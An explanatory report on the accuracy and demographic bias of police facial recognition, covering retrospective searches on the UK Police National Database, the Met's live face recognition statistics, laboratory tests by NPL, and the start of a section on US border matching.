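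The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use in December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test reports that, at the police setting, the matcher returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the gallery. In NPL's results, the hit rate was that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences in false positives were large. This suggests that the police setting was in that range. If so, the "limited set of circumstances" in which the *Summary* says the problem arises included the setting police normally used.

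Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office's own tests in 2022, after an upgrade to the matcher, had already found more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to the NPCC documents, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

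### The replacement matcher

The Home Office has bought a matcher from Idemia to replace Cognitec's and planned to start using it in 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested this matcher with the same volunteers and found a range of thresholds at which it made no errors in any group.

Checking whether the matcher's errors are spread more evenly across groups requires running it below that range. The table compares Cognitec at 0.80 with Idemia at 2,212, where their overall false positive rates are similar.

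| FPIR | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

Idemia's false matches are spread much more evenly between groups. Its false match rate for Black volunteers is 1.6 times the rate for white volunteers, compared with more than 100 times for Cognitec. NPL found no statistically significant differences between groups at this Idemia setting. This fits NIST's 2019 finding that Idemia's search algorithm had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

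However, a test with 401 people can miss a moderate difference. Black women had the highest or joint-highest FPIR at all four settings where NPL reported false positives for Idemia. At a looser threshold with an overall rate of 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but the differences among the six groups were still just short of statistically significant. NPL counts a system as equitable if its differences are not statistically significant. This is a weak standard because it is easier to meet with a smaller test. At very strict thresholds, miss rates also differed significantly. When the matcher found 95% of people overall, it found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men.

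### Is the bias solved, or inherent?

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says only that some settings produce no significant demographic variation. The second version is correct, and the difference matters because the same document leaves later changes to the national settings to policing "as a matter of operational policy". If the new matcher returns too few leads from grainy footage, forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold as they had in 2024, and NPL has not shown that the matcher performs equally across groups on such footage.

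The bias was still present in police searches after the Home Office announced the replacement. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that the algorithm used for retrospective searches was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage.

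The size and direction of racial differences in false matches depend on the algorithm, so the claim that face recognition is inherently biased does not fit the evidence either. The Chinese-developed algorithms reversed the pattern of more false matches for East Asian faces, and Idemia's matcher came much closer to equality than Cognitec's on the same pictures. In live face recognition, NPL found no significant group differences for the Corsight software at its two stricter settings. The higher false positive rates for women, children and the elderly were more consistent, appearing across most algorithms and datasets in 2019. But even these varied in size, so developers can probably reduce them.

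Developers may not have had much reason to reduce these differences. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that developers entered NIST's tests mainly to reduce misses overall, and that no one had formally specified how large a difference between groups an agency should tolerate. They suggested more varied training data, higher thresholds and features that can distinguish even twins. A buyer can also require even false positive rates across groups and test for them at the threshold it intends to use. Investigators need to know about the shift in scores between groups too, because it affects how strong a given score is as evidence.

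Even if a matcher had identical error rates for every group, false matches would still fall unevenly across the population. In the arrest figures NPL used, Black people account for almost 10% of arrests among the three ethnic groups but make up 4% of the population of England and Wales. If police searches and custody galleries have the same ethnic mix as arrests, an innocent Black person is more likely than an innocent white person to be in the gallery, and more of the probes will show someone who resembles them.

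## Why can a matcher do worse in police searches than in tests?

A matcher can do worse in police searches than in tests because detectives often have poorer images, search larger galleries and look for people who are not on file. Poor images mostly make the software miss the right person. Searching a large gallery, looking for someone who is not on file or setting a low match threshold mostly puts innocent people on the candidate list.

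### Poor probe images

British police search with images from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media, according to the Home Office. The Cognitec matcher found over 99% of people in a test that used much better pictures. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) required every face to be in focus, and the pictures had about 200 pixels between the eyes.

In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when that distance shrinks to five or six pixels. They blurred or shrank clear mugshots of 2,123 Black men, then searched galleries of up to 12,926 people with AdaFace, a matcher suited to low-quality images. They ran searches with and without the man's older photographs in the gallery. They set a threshold using clear pictures and kept it as the pictures got worse. For comparison, they worked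 out the threshold that would balance the two errors at each level of quality. Police could not do this, because it requires knowing who is in the gallery.

The table shows results for a gallery with two photographs of each person. A search counts as accepted if its top candidate reached the threshold, even if that candidate was the wrong person.

| Probe | Fixed threshold: mated searches accepted | Fixed threshold: non-mated searches accepted | Adjusted threshold: mated searches accepted | Adjusted threshold: non-mated searches accepted |
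|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mugshot | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Blurred | 33.0% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 9.0% |
| Shrunk to 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| Shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% | 0.0% | 64.4% | 34.9% |

With the smallest pictures, the matcher rejected almost every search for a man in the gallery at the fixed threshold, but it also rejected the strangers. At the lower threshold, it accepted about two-thirds of the searches for men in the gallery and 35% of the searches for strangers. The top candidate was the wrong man in 16% to 34% of the accepted searches for men in the gallery, depending on the gallery. Poor pictures therefore cause misses, and they lead to false matches if police lower the threshold to recover the lost leads. British forces pressed for a lower threshold in 2024 because they were getting too few leads, although nobody has published how poor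 their search pictures were.

The experiment damaged each picture in only one way. Real footage often combines blur with bad light, odd angles and partly hidden faces, so it may be harder to match.

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra tested more kinds of damage on computer-generated faces in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025). They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution one at a time, and searched a gallery of 167 faces with ArcFace, an open-source matcher. In each run, 83 probe images showed someone in the gallery and 84 did not, and they repeated the test 256 times.

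Misses rose as the pictures got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False positives peaked when pictures were close to their original quality, probably because damage lowers the scores for pictures of different people as well as for pictures of the same person. Low contrast and excessive brightness could still produce many false positives. The highest false positive rates were about a twentieth of the highest miss rates. The paper's discussion section describes both errors as rising with damage, but its results show this only for misses.

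Error rates were generally higher for women and Black people. As image quality fell, the gaps between groups widened for misses and narrowed for false positives. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and King, 2023) found that accuracy on very blurred or small pictures differed much more between men and women than between Black and white people.

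The low false positive rates in Cuellar's experiment do not apply to police searches, where the gallery can be 100,000 times as large. Generated faces are also an imperfect substitute for real ones. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) reports that accuracy on generated and real faces could differ substantially until the researchers corrected for the difference. Cuellar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in the worst conditions they tested. Their comparison uses NIST's face recognition rates for comparing one pair of high-quality images, so it does not support that conclusion for police searches.

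Some poor pictures cause more false matches even when the threshold stays the same. In one of Grother's examples, a face of only 32 by 24 pixels got a high score against a stranger's. In another, turning the head increased both false matches and missed matches. One possible reason is that the software processes damage to the image as part of the face. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening with severe air turbulence. The table summarises the evidence for a fixed threshold.

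| Problem with the probe | Misses | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | Rise steeply | Usually fall, but can rise in very small pictures |
| Blur | Rise steeply | Fall |
| Turned head | Rise | Little effect in Cuellar's test, a rise in Grother's example |
| Wrong brightness or contrast | Rise slightly | Can rise if the picture is too bright or has little contrast |

*An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* reports that compression and noise also reduce accuracy. None of these experiments covered photographs of screens, which an officer might take if they cannot export the footage. Such a photograph can add glare, distortion and another round of compression to any flaws in the original footage.

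### Edited probes

Some officers alter a poor picture before searching with it. Cuellar and colleagues cite a documented case in which an officer pasted facial features from high-resolution pictures onto a low-quality photograph of a suspect. The resulting face belongs to nobody. Grother explains that a morph, a picture blended from two faces, resembles both people. Pasted features could therefore raise the match score of the person they came from, or of anyone with similar features. Error rates from tests on unedited photographs do not apply to searches with edited pictures.

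Operators can also help the software without changing the face. Cognitec's product lets them mark the eyes by hand, and NPL did this for 28 probes whose first results looked wrong. In some cases the software had failed to find the eyes, and in others it had picked up a small face in the background. A hurried operator might not notice such a problem and could miss people whom NPL's testers found.

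### Old photographs and old software

Poor or outdated photographs in the gallery also cause misses. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of Scottish custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for face matching. A search may therefore miss people whose photographs are on file.

Grother lists long-term ageing among the main causes of the errors that remain in current software. An old photograph can also hide evidence that a candidate is the wrong person. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software had returned an old booking photograph of Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested. She was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention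 a pregnancy.

Police may also be using software that is several versions behind. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the Police National Database was still running version 5.5, from 2020, when version 5.9 was current. Wilding and Boffey report that after an earlier upgrade, which gave the database a new search algorithm in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches. If both versions ran the same searches, the old one had missed most of the correct matches that the new one found.

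### Larger galleries

Even with an excellent probe, a larger gallery gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N strangers in the gallery stay below the threshold is (1 − FMR)^N, which gives the formula introduced earlier:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

NPL measured an FPIR of 0.2% for the Cognitec matcher on about 180,000 images at a threshold of 0.85, meaning that it returned a stranger in one non-mated search in 500. Solving the formula for FMR gives about one in 90 million. POST puts the Police National Database at 16.5 million records. For a database that size, about 92 times as large as NPL's, the formula gives an FPIR of about 17% at the same threshold, or about one non-mated search in six.

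This is an illustration, not an estimate of the database's real error rate. NPL's 0.2% is rounded, so the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give a result between about 13% and just over 20%. The 0.2% is also based on only about eight false positives.

The comparisons are not independent, either. A gallery often contains several photographs of the same person, and if one resembles the probe, the others probably do too. Some probes also resemble unusually many strangers. Both effects concentrate the false matches in fewer searches, which would bring the true rate below 17%.

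The make-up of the gallery can change the result even more. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) reports that false matches were about a tenth as common between demographic groups as within them. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* therefore gives a version of the formula that uses a separate false match rate and number of people for each group.

For Black women, the estimated rate depends heavily on the make-up of the national database. Their FPIR at 0.85 was 1.2% in NPL's gallery, which had about 30,000 pictures of Black women. If the national database had the same make-up as that gallery, the formula would give a rate of about 67% for them. If its make-up matched arrests instead, it would hold about 167,000 pictures of Black women, and the rate would be between 6% and 7%, counting only matches within the group.

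Some products adjust their scores for gallery size. *Comparison Scores*, by the supplier Aware, describes subtracting the logarithm of the gallery size from each score. On Aware's scale, a gallery 92 times as large would lower every score by almost 2 points. The FPIR would stay about the same, but some true matches would fall below the threshold. NPL tested Cognitec's software with only one gallery size, so its results do not show whether the FPIR would grow with a larger gallery.

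Police figures suggest that the formula may overstate the real rate. If police usually set the threshold at about 0.80, as NPL's hit rates suggest, the formula converts the measured FPIR of 2.7% to 92%. Searches for people in the gallery would also nearly always return someone, so most searches should have produced a potential match. Only 56% did before police raised the threshold in 2024. Low scores from poor probes, a different threshold or any of the factors above could explain the difference.

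A larger gallery also makes the false candidates more convincing. NIST found that strangers tended to score higher in larger galleries, which contain more people who look alike. Argueta and colleagues put the closest-matching stranger from galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots into photo lineups. Witnesses were more likely to make a wrong identification, and more confident in it, when the stranger came from a larger gallery.

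### When the person is not in the gallery

If the person in the probe is not on file, every candidate the matcher returns is wrong. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues warn that the top candidate's score does not reliably show whether this has happened.

The share of candidates who are the wrong person therefore depends heavily on how often the right person is in the gallery. The table compares two invented cases, in which 80% and 10% of searches are for people in the gallery. In the rows with a threshold, the matcher finds 97.4% of the people in the gallery, as Cognitec's did at a threshold of 0.85. The FPIR of 17% comes from the illustration above.

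| Setting | Wrong top candidates if 80% are on file | Wrong top candidates if 10% are on file |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, FPIR of 0.2% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| Threshold, FPIR of 17% | 4% | 61% |
| No threshold | 20% | 90% |

For example, suppose police run 1,000 searches with an FPIR of 17%, and 100 of the people they are looking for are on file. The software returns about 97 of those 100, along with strangers in 153 of the other 900 searches, so 61% of the top candidates are wrong. If 800 people are on file, the same software at the same threshold returns about 779 of them, along with strangers in 34 of the other 200 searches.

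An agency's rules on keeping photographs affect how often the person in a probe is missing from the gallery. Police Scotland, for instance, removes pictures of people who were arrested but not convicted, unless they have earlier convictions. This keeps many innocent people off candidate lists, but it also makes it more likely that a probe shows someone who is not in the gallery.

Without a threshold, the candidate list can be very long. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, the Michigan State Police considered a list of 243 images, and the examiner chose the one ranked ninth, according to Argueta and colleagues.

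Researchers are looking for better ways to tell when a person is not in the gallery. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues check how the top candidate's other photographs rank. A stranger may come first because of a similar beard, expression or lighting, but his other photographs will often lack that resemblance and rank lower. Pangelinan and colleagues run ten matchers and accept a candidate only if all ten put the same person first. In the gallery with two photographs of each person, and with the smallest pictures, this rule accepted a candidate in 33% of mated searches and 1.6% of non-mated ones. When the matchers agreed in a mated search, the candidate was the right man at least 97% of the time.

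With clear pictures, this method wrongly accepted 6.1% of searches for people who were not in the gallery, compared with 0.2% for an ordinary threshold. It may also work less well in a gallery of millions, where one strong lookalike could fool all ten matchers. Pangelinan and colleagues know of no standard for deciding whether a person is in the gallery, and warn that police systems may return the top candidate without checking. A human reviewer then has to spot any error, and *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) links reviewers' success to the algorithm and its security settings.

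### What police figures show

Police ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to POST, but there is little information about their outcomes. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) reports that Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches on the Police National Database in 2023–24, which produced 57 matches or leads (1.5%). The force does not collect data on how effective the searches are, so it is unclear how many of the 57 were correct. For the same year, the review lists 31,078 searches by London's Metropolitan Police and 5,290 by Greater Manchester Police, but gives no outcomes for them. Cuellar and colleagues estimate that at least 3,750 state and local agencies in the United States use face recognition, but they also give no outcomes.

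The Scottish figure is far below the 56% of searches that returned a potential match across British forces. One explanation is that the 56% counts what the software returned, while the 57 are the results that officers kept after review. If the software returned candidates as often in Scotland, it did so in about 2,100 searches, and officers rejected the candidates in nearly all of them. But the Commissioner describes the remaining searches as producing no potential matches, so "potential match" may mean different things in the two sources.

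None of these figures is an error rate. A search may correctly produce no lead because the person is not on file, or it may fail because the software missed them or a reviewer rejected the right candidate. An unconfirmed lead may name the right person in a case that police dropped for lack of other evidence, or it may name the wrong person, whom nobody ruled out. The number of false matches therefore lies somewhere between the number of proven mistakes and the number of unconfirmed leads. To measure misses and false matches, a force would need evidence independent of the search to establish who was in each probe, and would need to know whether that person was in the gallery, even when the search returned nobody.

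## How often does live face recognition flag the wrong person?

Police forces that use live face recognition now report roughly one false alert for every 150,000 to 500,000 faces scanned. The share of alerts that are wrong varies much more. It was about one in 200 for London's Metropolitan Police over a recent year, but in a trial at London railway stations, the only alert was false.

### Faces scanned and alerts raised

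Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces. The system raised 2,077 alerts, and the force counted 10 of them as false. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003% of faces scanned. Dividing the 10 false alerts by the 2,077 total alerts gives 0.48%.

A passer-by who is not on the watchlist has about a one in 315,000 chance of being wrongly flagged each time he walks past a camera. This is the rate per face. Once the system has flagged him, the relevant figure is the rate per alert, and about one alert in 208 was wrong. An officer who tells him that the system errs only 0.0003% of the time understates the chance of a mistake by a factor of about 1,500.

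The rate per face is also an average over people at very different risk. In February 2024 the Met's system flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker, as his brother, who was on the watchlist, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. One in 315,000 is a poor estimate of the risk for a man whose brother is wanted by police. Officers held Thompson for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints although he showed them several identity documents, the South West Londoner reports. His case predates the ten false alerts in the annual figures. Officers did not stop four of the people in those alerts, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

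A correct alert does not always give police grounds for an arrest. The Met made only 962 arrests from about 2,067 correct alerts, partly because its watchlists include people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders. Officers stop these people to check that they are keeping to their conditions. The 0.48% figure therefore counts only misidentifications.

### When few wanted people walk past

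In February 2026 the British Transport Police began a trial of NEC's NeoFace software on station concourses in London, looking for people wanted by police or the courts and people under court orders. By late September the system had scanned more than 500,000 faces and made one false match, and it had not directly led to any arrests, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

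This is one false alert in over 500,000 faces, slightly better than the Met's record, but the error rate per alert is 100%. The table uses an invented example to show how both can be true. In it, a million people pass a camera, and the system finds 80% of those on the watchlist and wrongly flags three in every million of the others.

| Listed people among the million | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
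|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 80 | 3 | 4% |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 79% |
| None | 0 | 3 | 100% |

The Met is close to the top row, with about 660 correct alerts per million faces. Its pilot in Croydon, south London, is a good comparison for the railway trial because the crowds were of similar size. Between October 2025 and March 2026, more than 470,000 people walked past the pilot's fixed cameras and there was one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. But the pilot led to 173 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most one alert in 174 was wrong.

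At the Met's average rate, the railway cameras should have produced about 330 correct alerts, but they produced none. The surveillance expert Fraser Sampson, quoted in Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), says that the location, the time of day, the make-up of the watchlist and the chance that particular people are present all have to be favourable. That may fully explain the lack of correct alerts, but the system may also have missed listed people who walked past. Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reports that British Transport Police has since extended the trial to Underground stations and until November.

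Police in Western Australia ran a five-month trial that ended on 31 October 2026. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports final totals of 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect, and 122 arrests. The force puts the error rate at 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes that calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.1%, more than six times the Met's. The table shows where that gap comes from.

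| | Metropolitan Police | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned for each false alert | 315,000 | 153,000 |
| Faces scanned for each alert of any kind | 1,500 | 4,700 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 0.48% | 3.1% |

False alerts were about twice as frequent per face in Western Australia, and alerts of any kind were about a third as frequent, so the share of alerts that were false was about six times as high. With only 9 and 10 false alerts to compare, the twofold difference could be due to chance. The overall alert rate depends heavily on the site. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras raised one alert for every 15,000 faces, about a third of the rate for the whole trial. Police arrested nobody because of a false alert, but all nine led to an interaction with officers.

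### The early trials and what changed

The first British deployments did far worse. Records from South Wales Police, reported by thevergetoday.pages.dev, show 2,685 alerts at 15 events, of which 2,451 (91%) were false. Most of the alerts came from the 2017 Champions League final, where the system flagged 2,470 people, 173 of them correctly. At the other 14 events, 72% of alerts were false. The South West Londoner reports that 87.5% of alerts in London were false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025.

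Better software accounts for much of the improvement. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a test for NPL, compares the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police were using in 2022 with earlier versions. The older software found about 72% of people on the watchlist and wrongly flagged one passer-by in 1,000, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. The newer software found 89% and would wrongly flag about one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Because each face is checked against more images on the longer watchlist, this means the false match rate per comparison fell roughly 20-fold.

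The Met also usually sets a stricter threshold than NEC's default of 0.60. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 0.64 as the force's usual setting and 0.60 as its minimum. Better watchlist images may have helped to bring about the improvement in London, since Mansfield notes that poor images tended to cause more false alerts in earlier deployments. Shorter watchlists probably do not explain it, because London's lists had grown to nearly 10,000 images by 2022.

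Some of the apparent change comes from how people count. Reports on the early trials usually divided false alerts by all alerts, while forces now publicise false alerts per face scanned, which would have given a much lower figure in 2017 too. Even the number of faces is uncertain. For 2025, the Met reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces, but a barrister for Thompson put the number of faces at around four million, according to Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*. Software can also log two appearances when one person walks past two cameras. A force that does not merge them gets a higher face count and therefore a lower rate of false alerts per face.

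### NPL's test of the NEC software

To measure both kinds of error, Mansfield needed to know who was walking past the camera. About 400 volunteers wore barcoded badges at the five deployments described earlier, in London and Cardiff. Staff scanned the badges after every walk through the crowd, logging about 4,000 passes. NPL later replayed the video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody images, about 20 times as large as any that police had used, to produce enough false alerts to study. It ran the video once with the volunteers on the watchlist to count misses, and once without them to count false alerts.

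NPL reused the footage for its 2026 test of Corsight's software. The hit rates and FPIRs in the table are shares of the volunteers' passes.

| NEC threshold | Hit rate | FPIR | Corsight threshold | Hit rate | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 45 | 94% | 1.20% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 50 | 92% | 0.52% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 55 | 89% | 0.17% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 60 | 87% | 0.05% |
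| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 63 | 83% | 0.00% |

The NEC figures are for the default face-detection settings. At a threshold of 0.60, accepting poorer views of faces raised the hit rate to 89%, the figure in the study's summary, and the FPIR to 0.30%. At 0.64, the Met's usual threshold, the software missed about one pass in five. A force that quotes the 89% hit rate alongside its own false alert rate at 0.64 is combining results from two settings.

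For a realistic watchlist, NPL scales the FPIR down in proportion to the watchlist's length. With a watchlist of 10,000 images and a threshold of 0.60, the Met's three million faces would have produced about 535 false alerts. At 0.64, NPL saw no false alerts, but 4,000 passes are too few to measure a very low rate. NPL could conclude only that the rate would be below 0.004%, which would mean fewer than about 126 false alerts among the Met's faces. The Met counted 10, which is within that limit but much lower than the test could have predicted.

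The hit rate also fell with crowding, from 91% when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera to 85% when there were more. On the busiest day, the software recognised volunteers under 170 cm tall on only 77% of their passes, compared with 91% for taller people, probably because others blocked the camera's view. In Cardiff, extreme heat caused the cameras to fail, and the replacement performed poorly until NPL adjusted the software to accept smaller and less front-on faces.

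Black volunteers made 29% of the passes but were 22 of the 33 people the software wrongly flagged at a threshold of 0.56, a statistically significant excess. White volunteers made 45% of the passes and were 3 of the 33. At 0.60, with the adjusted settings, the software wrongly flagged only seven people (four Asian and three Black), too few to show a significant difference. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher where possible.

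### Corsight's software and the pause in Essex

The Corsight results follow a similar pattern. At a threshold of 50, the FPIR was 2.67% for Black women, 0.59% for Black men and zero for white people of either sex. At a threshold of 55, three volunteers triggered seven false alerts in total, too few for NPL to find a significant difference between groups.

NPL's percentages imply that five of those seven alerts were for one Black woman, who was flagged on about half of her walks past the cameras. A shorter watchlist would be less likely to include her lookalike. But if it did, the software would probably still flag her about half the time, however low the average rate. False alerts of this kind would repeatedly affect the same person if she regularly walked past the cameras.

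NPL's judgment of whether the software is equitable depends on the size of the watchlist as well as the threshold. Even when groups differ significantly, NPL considers the software equitable if the worst-affected group's FPIR is below one in 1,000, a limit taken from College of Policing guidance. At a threshold of 50, the FPIR for Black women would be 0.267% with 18,000 images on the watchlist and 0.027% with 1,800. NPL therefore judges the software inequitable with the larger watchlist and equitable with the smaller one, although the ratio between the groups' rates is the same. The limit is loose by current standards, since one false alert per 1,000 faces would have given the Met more than 3,000 false alerts in a year.

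Essex Police's live face recognition, which used Corsight's software, produced one incorrect alert out of 61, from 383,356 match attempts over 38 deployments, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the force temporarily paused its deployments for further evaluation after an initial assessment warned of potential demographic bias. One false alert is too few to show whether errors fall evenly between groups, so the force needed a separate test.

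### Eight out of ten

Eight of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black. The Met says the sample is very small and that any demographic imbalances are "not statistically significant", according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called the figure disturbing.

Ten cases are enough to test some explanations. If the system were equally likely to wrongly flag any passer-by, the number of Black people among the ten would depend on their share of the people scanned. The table gives the probability that at least eight of the ten would be Black for several possible shares.

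| Black share of unlisted people scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 20% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 630 |
| 40% | 1 in 81 |
| 50% | 1 in 18 |
| 60% | 1 in 6 |

By the usual 5% standard, the result is compatible with equal treatment only if Black people made up close to half of those scanned, or more. The South West Londoner reports that the Met attributes the demographic imbalance in its alerts to where it deploys the cameras. Location does matter. The right comparison group is the people who walked past the cameras and were not on the watchlist. London's overall population is the wrong group if the cameras are mostly in areas with many Black residents. The 2,077 alerts are also the wrong group, because nearly all of them were correct and so mainly reflect who was on the watchlist. The system deletes unlisted people's biometric data immediately,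 but a force could estimate their demographic mix by sampling its video, much as NPL estimated crowd sizes by counting one minute in every 30.

Even a correct finding of "not statistically significant" would not show that the rates are equal. Suppose 30% of the people scanned are Black and the system wrongly flags them at twice the rate of everyone else. A test on ten false alerts would detect that difference less than a third of the time.

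NPL's study does not fill this gap. The Met relies on the study's finding of no significant bias at thresholds of 0.60 or above, but Professor Pete Fussey says the sample was too small to support that claim, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. He is right about the strictest setting, 0.64, because the test produced no false alerts there and so cannot show who would receive them. NPL's Tony Mansfield told MPs that the system showed bias against Black people at low thresholds but that he believed police did not use those settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. But a stricter threshold does not necessarily reduce the ratio between groups' false alert rates.

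The Met's figures and the tests at lower thresholds both suggest a higher rate of false alerts for Black people, so the difference is probably real unless Black people were about half of those scanned. Its cause is less clear. Most false matches are between people of the same group, so a watchlist with many Black people on it would also produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, even if the matcher treated every group alike. Only eight people were affected in a year, but the Met plans to scan more faces.

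### The misses nobody counts

A false alert leaves a record, and an officer usually discovers the mistake by comparing the two pictures or speaking to the person. When the software fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, there is no alert to check, and the system deletes that person's biometric data along with everyone else's.

An alert can be confirmed as false only if somebody establishes who the person was. Mansfield discarded every alert involving members of the public in the test footage because NPL could not tell which were correct. In real deployments, a person may disappear into the crowd before an officer reaches them, and the force's error rate then depends on how it counts that alert.

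NPL's hit rates allow a rough estimate of the misses. If the Met's system found 79% of the listed people who walked past, its 2,067 correct alerts imply about 2,600 passes by listed people and around 550 misses. The true number of misses could well be higher. NPL used watchlist photographs taken on the same day as the video, while police may have only an old picture. It also told volunteers to walk through the camera's view and not look down at their phones, whereas a wanted person who sees the signs can turn around.

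The same calculation gives zero misses for the railway trial because there were no correct alerts, and it would do so even if the cameras were failing to recognise anyone. If the cameras worked as well as in NPL's test at 0.64, the chance of missing three listed people out of three would be only about 1 in 100. Either almost nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras in more than 500,000 scans, or the system performed much worse than in the test. Sending volunteers past the cameras with their own pictures on the watchlist would have shown which was the case.

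## How accurate is face matching at borders and in immigration enforcement?

Face matching works well at US border checkpoints, where Customs and Border Protection (CBP) estimates that its system correctly accepts at least 98% of travellers. Many of the recorded failures involved travellers who were never photographed. There is much less evidence on how accurate face matching is when immigration officers scan faces in the street. Their phone app has access to about 200 million images, and in one documented case it gave two wrong names for the same woman.

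### Why a checkpoint is an easier setting

CBP's parent department, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), explains how the matching works in its final rule on border photographs (Federal Register, 2025). Before a flight arrives or leaves, the system uses the passenger list to build a gallery of photographs of those passengers that the government already holds, from passports, visas and earlier crossings. Each traveller looks into a camera, and the system searches the gallery for a match. Pedestrians at land borders are not on a passenger list, so where possible CBP compares each of them one-to-one with the photograph in their travel document.

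The small gallery keeps false matches rare. With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million and independent comparisons, searching a gallery of 300 passengers for someone who isn't in it would return a false match about once in 3,300 searches. CBP can therefore set a lower threshold than a police force with millions of records, and it will miss fewer people. The gallery also often holds several pictures of each traveller, which improves accuracy. When NIST simulated flight boarding in 2021, every algorithm improved greatly once there were about six earlier pictures of each passenger.

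Most travellers also want the system to recognise them, so they stand still and face the camera. Some cameras show them their own picture so they can adjust their pose. If the match fails, they can try again. If 2% of travellers failed at random on each attempt, only 0.04% would fail twice. In practice the second attempt helps less, because it cannot fix an old or missing gallery photograph. It also gives an impostor another chance.

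When the system finds no match, an officer or airline employee checks the passport by hand. On arrival, the officer can also take fingerprints.

### Failed matches and missing photographs

*Progress Made, but CBP Faces Challenges Implementing a Biometric Capability* (2018), a report by the DHS inspector general, reviews a 2017 pilot at departure gates in nine airports. The system could match 98% of passengers, but CBP biometrically confirmed the identity of only 85% of all those it processed. The inspector general attributes the shortfall to problems including poor network connections, too few dedicated staff and boarding times shortened by flight delays.

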